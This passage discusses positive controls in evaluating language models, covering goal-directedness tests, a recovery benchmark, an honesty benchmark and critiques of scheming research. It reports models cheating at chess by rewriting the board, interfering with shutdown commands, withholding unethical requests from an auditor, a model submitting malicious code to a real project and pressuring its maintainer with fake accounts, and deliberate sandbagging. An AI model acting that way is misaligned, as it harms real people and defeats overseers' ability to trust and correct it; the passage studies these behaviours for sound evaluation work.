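A language model may leave out a fact it could have stated, break a rule it could have followed or skimp on a step it could have carried out. The positive control is to ask the model for that one thing alone. Suppose a model drafts a letter that treats an expired contract as valid. If it is given the same documents, asked only whether the contract has expired, and answers correctly, then it had the information and could read it.

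Experimenters can test whether a model knows a fact by asking it a separate question, without building a maze. But the question removes everything that competes with the fact, just as a single-option test removes the gem, and it draws attention to something the model might not otherwise have considered. A question can also add difficulties of its own, as Hu and Frank found with grammar.

### Measuring blocks

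Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model can do its best and still score badly, so they compare each model's score with what that model could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

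GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-effort score − random score)

All three scores are averages, and the random score is what a program would get by acting at random. A model that uses its abilities fully has a GD of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a GD of 0. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged what the model could do.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model handles the blocks by typing commands. One command measures a block's height, with a typical error of 10 per cent. According to the instructions, readings are noisy, repeating them gives a better estimate, and the model can take as many as it likes. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

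As a control, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only for the height of a single block. They recorded the model's errors and used them to simulate the same model building a tower at full effort. The simulation takes the true heights of the blocks from a real run, adds a randomly chosen recorded error to each, picks the two blocks that then appear tallest, and records their true combined height. It repeats this 10,000 times.

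With four blocks, the two tallest add up to 17 centimetres on average, and two picked at random add up to 15. Suppose a model's measuring errors would let it reach 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2:

GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67

The model has then achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability would allow.

Everitt and colleagues also set three harder tasks. In one, the model has to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while some of its actions randomly go wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The last task combines building with measuring. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks.

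Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the measuring tasks were close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Taking fewer readings can be sensible. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, saw that two were probably the tallest, measured only those two three more times each, and built the best possible tower. A model choosing the tallest two blocks can ignore one that is obviously short, whereas it would need precision to report that block's height. The formula allows for this because it scores the tower, not the number of readings. Most models' towers were still worse than their measuring ability predicted.

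### Unwilling or overloaded

Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability. But the models may have been less able to measure carefully while also planning a tower, much as a patient with extinction can detect a moving finger only when no other finger is moving.

Models often do worse as the text they work from gets longer, which could cause such a loss. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. They asked for the height of one block, then the next, and finally asked the model to build the tower. The text was at least as long as in the ordinary task, yet the models generally did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, and the researchers did not run this check on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

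The check makes length an unlikely explanation for most of the Gemini results, but it also removed the need to plan a tower or decide when to move on while measuring the first block. A model that cannot measure carefully while planning a tower would therefore pass. A stricter version would announce the tower at the start and then ask for the heights one by one, so that the model still had the larger goal while measuring.

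Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a chosen arrangement about as well within the larger task as on its own, so the larger task did not make them worse at everything. This does not rule out overload, because building comes last, when little else is left to do, while measuring comes first. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether the models become less impatient towards the end, but a model that was overloaded at the beginning would show the same pattern.

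One transcript supports their interpretation more directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were within 0.64 centimetres of each other, which is less than the typical error for blocks of that height. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers. It must have recognised the need for more readings, since it had just stated it, and it could easily have repeated a command it had already used five times. This is only one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, but they could search the other transcripts for similar remarks and count them.

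Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement contained no information about blocks, so the model could already do better than it usually did. But its score remained well below the full-effort prediction, and the rest of the gap could be due to either lack of effort or overload. A simple next step would be to tell the model to measure every block ten times before building. If it did so and the gap closed, overload would be a poor explanation.

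Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across five models and many kinds of task. Telling a model that a task was meaningless reduced its effort and the quality of its answers, as judged by another language model. Encouraging messages had mixed effects. The discouragement did not change the models' weights, so the poorer answers show that a model can have an ability and use less of it. However, a model may treat "this is meaningless" as a request for a short answer.

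Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how motivated they were. The answers separated into a "want" factor (interest, challenge and value) and an "able" factor (mastery and a lack of fear). The two factors were fairly strongly correlated (r = 0.66), and both predicted the overall rating. A low rating could therefore reflect a low score on either factor, so asking a model how motivated it is cannot replace testing what it can do.

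The goal-directedness formula has a weakness that better prompts would not fix. It estimates a model's ability from how it measured a single block, and a model can be careless there too. In one single-block run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings and missed the true height by 0.2 centimetres, though it could have taken any number. If the model in the earlier example were just as careless on the subtask, its predicted tower might fall from 16.8 to 16.2 centimetres, and its GD would rise from 0.67 to 1. Everitt and colleagues say they assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. Their results support this on average, since the models measured more in the subtask, but the results don't show that any model did its best there.

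Even if the models were unwilling to measure, they may still have cared how tall the tower was. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model with those tendencies might value a tall tower and still stop measuring early, just as the dopamine-depleted rats liked four pellets but would not climb for them.

### Counting only the runs where the control succeeded

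*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a control to decide which failures to count. It tests agents that carry out office tasks with software tools, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money. In the main experiment, an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost. An agent that charges a customer and gets no confirmation may charge the customer again.

An agent that can't renew a subscription even without the fault would also fail this test. To rule out such failures, Sah and colleagues ran every trial twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without it as a positive control. They tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, with three methods of recovering from the fault. For each method, the agents passed the control in 802 of 960 trials, and only those 802 counted towards the main measure of recovery.

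| Recovery method | Controls passed | Recovered, all trials | Recovered, trials with a passed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 802 of 960 | 36% | 43% |
| Repeat it with a label that marks it as a repeat | 802 of 960 | 45% | 53% |
| Keep a local record of actions | 802 of 960 | 37% | 44% |

On one task, which involved swapping pieces of a stored file, no agent passed the control. Counting those trials would have made recovery look worse without adding any evidence about it. Leaving them out limits the result to tasks the agents can do.

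UndoBench measures recovery, so a failure on it is not evidence about motives. The control shows that the agent could complete the task when every confirmation arrived, but not that it could have found out whether a lost confirmation meant a failed payment. Much of the outcome also depended on software outside the model, so the same model would look careless or careful depending on the payment server. With simple repetition, agents recovered in 40 per cent of the subscription trials that counted, but they recovered in all of them when each request carried a label that the server could recognise.

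### Lies, mistakes and odd chess moves

A false statement may be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the speaker believes. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tests what a model believes before counting a false statement as a lie. It asks the model about a fact in neutral circumstances, and separately puts it in a situation with some pressure to say something else. The model might have to answer a journalist on behalf of a company whose product has been recalled. If it tells the journalist there was no recall, but says in neutral circumstances that there was, the benchmark counts a lie. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is mistaken. If its neutral answers contradict each other, it has no settled belief to lie about.

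Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A test that counted only false statements would have made larger models seem more honest because they know more.

The control has the same limit as a test with a lone coin, because it only establishes what a model says when nothing competes with the truth. Giving the model the role of a company spokesman might change more than its incentive. The model could take the conversation for fiction and say false things without trying to deceive anyone. Telling it that the journalist will publish the answer as fact would make that explanation less likely.

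Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, has often lacked such controls. One of their examples is an experiment in which language models played chess against a strong program and sometimes cheated by altering the record of the board. They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But the researchers who ran the experiment also counted unexpected moves as hacking, because an agent might make one to confuse its opponent, though it might also make one because it is bad at chess.

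To test whether a language model made an odd chess move against a strong program because it plays poorly, the experimenter could show it the same position as a puzzle, with no opponent to confuse, and ask for the best move. If it suggests the same odd move, poor chess is the likely reason. If it finds a good move in the puzzle and plays the odd one only against the program, the odd move needs another explanation, which still might not be a plan to cheat.

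In one experiment, a model playing an assistant at an electric-vehicle company received a request to write positive comments about the company's research. It later learned that the company was being audited, and an auditor asked a question that invited it to report any unethical requests. The model did not mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have considered the request unethical. The experimenter could test this by showing the request to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether it is unethical. The experimenter could also ask the model in the original conversation to list every request it had received, to check that it could still retrieve the one it left out. The omission would be a good candidate for concealment only if the fresh copy called the request unethical and the original model included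 it in the list.

The chimp in the title of Summerfield and colleagues' paper was one of several apes that researchers tried to teach sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new description, but nobody had counted how often she produced pairs of signs that described nothing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all his own chimpanzee's signing and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting it. Much of the rest could be explained by the chimpanzee continuing to sign until it got food. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on AI scheming, and the same readiness to attribute human motives.

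The comparison is fairer to some studies than to others. A single well-documented case can show that a model can do something, just as one group of fish that learns a task shows that fish can learn it. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote researchers who claimed only this, calling a simulated case of insider trading an existence proof. Controls matter most for claims about why the model did it and how often it would do so elsewhere. A cautious developer might also act on a worrying anecdote before anyone has run the controls, because waiting could do more harm than a false alarm.

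### Two instructions about shutting down

A dispute from 2025 shows how much a test's result can depend on whether the model knows what the experimenter wants. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues report that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

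Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear statement of which came first. When they rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. The models could evidently comply and did so once the priority was clear, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to stay running. Palisade later tested more models with its own clearer instructions. Several interfered less often, but some still interfered.

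Both results can be right. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the original behaviour, but they don't explain well why some models kept interfering after the instructions were clear. Those models may still have had no interest in survival, since an agent determined to finish its maths problems would also prevent a shutdown. An experimenter could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem, when only self-preservation would give the model a reason to interfere. The experimenter could also interrupt the problems without shutting anything down.

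Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the story. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better. Many scheming experiments have a similar structure, but a model wavering between desserts would not make anyone worry about human extinction. If a model ignored a clear order about dessert as often as a clear order about shutdown, its problem would be with following orders in general.

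### Asking an attacker about its target

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Summerfield and colleagues work, had an incident while running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and some safety filters were off because, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, AISI tests for misuse under deliberately permissive conditions. Mythos 5 found a software project on the real internet, submitted malicious code to it, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

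While it worked, the model called the maintainer a "persona", as if he or she were a character in the exercise. It may have been unable to tell that the target was real, or it may have had enough evidence to tell and attacked anyway.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went in, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added between 0 and 16 clarifications saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task from each version or asked it about the maintainer and the limits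 of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine clarification levels.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking, or at least preparing an attack, in every continuation.

The model may have paid little attention to the summary once it was back at work, and one further condition tests this. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that had 16 clarifications, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs, so it could read the summary, act on it and refrain from attacking. The three attacks are worrying in themselves, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally come from the user or the developer, not from a summary.

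However, obeying an order is easier than working out from the facts that an attack would be wrong. Mythos 5's answers to the separate questions show that it could also work this out, at least when the question directed it to. They do not establish that it reached the same conclusion while attacking.

Across the models tested, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs with an attack. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 a question after every step of the runs with 16 clarifications, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. An answer given before the attack is therefore a poor guide to what the model would have said during it.

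In a separate set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly mentioned alignment 45 per cent of the time. Asking evidently prompted a conclusion that had seldom appeared in the model's reasoning as it worked.

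The wording of the question also affected the results. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Asking about harm may have prompted some of the answers by suggesting that harm was possible.

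Three explanations of the attacks remain. Mythos 5 may have believed the target was real and attacked anyway, it may never have considered whether the target was real, or the task may have pushed it towards the convenient belief that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues favour the last explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common kind relied on the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of reasoning ability does not explain them.

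The model's bad arguments all point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, and people tend to need worse arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one. A better test would give the model a task it could finish only if the maintainer were real, such as getting a comment from an independent human expert. If its bad arguments then supported the maintainer being real, the task would probably be causing them. If it still argued that the maintainer was simulated, it may just be too ready to believe in simulations.

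An experimenter could also ask the question, leave the model's answer in the record and let the model continue. If the model then stopped, that would suggest it had not been considering the harm before. If it said that a real person would suffer and immediately attacked anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that it disregarded the harm.

Every replay shares one difficulty: its target is simulated. A model that says so is correct, even if its reasons are bad. In a September 2026 assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic found that the models in its reproductions took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and it was cautious about applying the results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that models have said the same about real environments, so evaluators should not dismiss bad behaviour because a model called the situation a simulation.

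### Models that did not attack

The same investigation raises the opposite problem, that a model may behave well because it lacks the ability to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning in the runs where the models did not try.

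| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
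| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. A positive control would remove the obstacles, for instance by giving the model an email account and a login to the site that hosts the code. If GPT-5.5 still held back, its score would be evidence of restraint. Opus 4.8 needs a different control, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the exercise was over. Its 8 per cent may therefore be too low, just as a robot given too few steps may fail to reach a sofa.

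The result for Opus 5.5 is further complicated because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot settle this with their own data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need exercises that the newer models do not recognise as tests, and these become harder to design as the models improve.

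### When the model hides an ability

So far a failed control has meant that the subject was unable, indifferent or distracted. A language model that can recognise a test might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Summerfield and colleagues describe two experiments in which language models underperformed on tasks they could do. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers might be dangerous, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that this shows only that models follow instructions. That is a good objection to the claim that models hide abilities of their own accord, but the experiment does show that a model can answer wrongly on request when it could answer correctly. In the other experiment, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of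 its test questions right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

The researchers could detect the hidden ability in both cases because they had supplied the reason for hiding it. They could remove that reason and test the same model on the same questions, which gave them a positive control. If a model had a reason nobody knew about, researchers would have no obvious condition in which to expect its best work.

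A model can deliberately fail a control that it is able to pass, which makes a failure harder to interpret, particularly if the model has something to gain from seeming weak. It can't choose to solve a hard problem that is beyond its ability, so passing a control is still good evidence of ability, provided the model has not seen the answers or found a way to cheat.

Sandbagging would also distort the goal-directedness score. In the earlier example, the model's towers averaged 16.2 centimetres. If the model measured badly on purpose when measuring was its only task, so that the simulation predicted towers of 15.6 centimetres, its GD would be 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. Researchers can tell from a score above 1 that they have underestimated the model. But if the model held back equally in both tasks, its score would be 1, and it would look like a weak model doing its best.

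An experimenter can look for a hidden ability by briefly retraining a copy of the model on correct answers, which Chen and colleagues' definition accepts as a way to prove a capability. The experimenter should then test the copy on questions left out of the retraining. As with teaching the CoinRun agent about gates, a copy that improves much faster than a model known to lack the ability probably had it already. If the copy does not improve, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but the retraining may also have failed to remove whatever made the model hold back.
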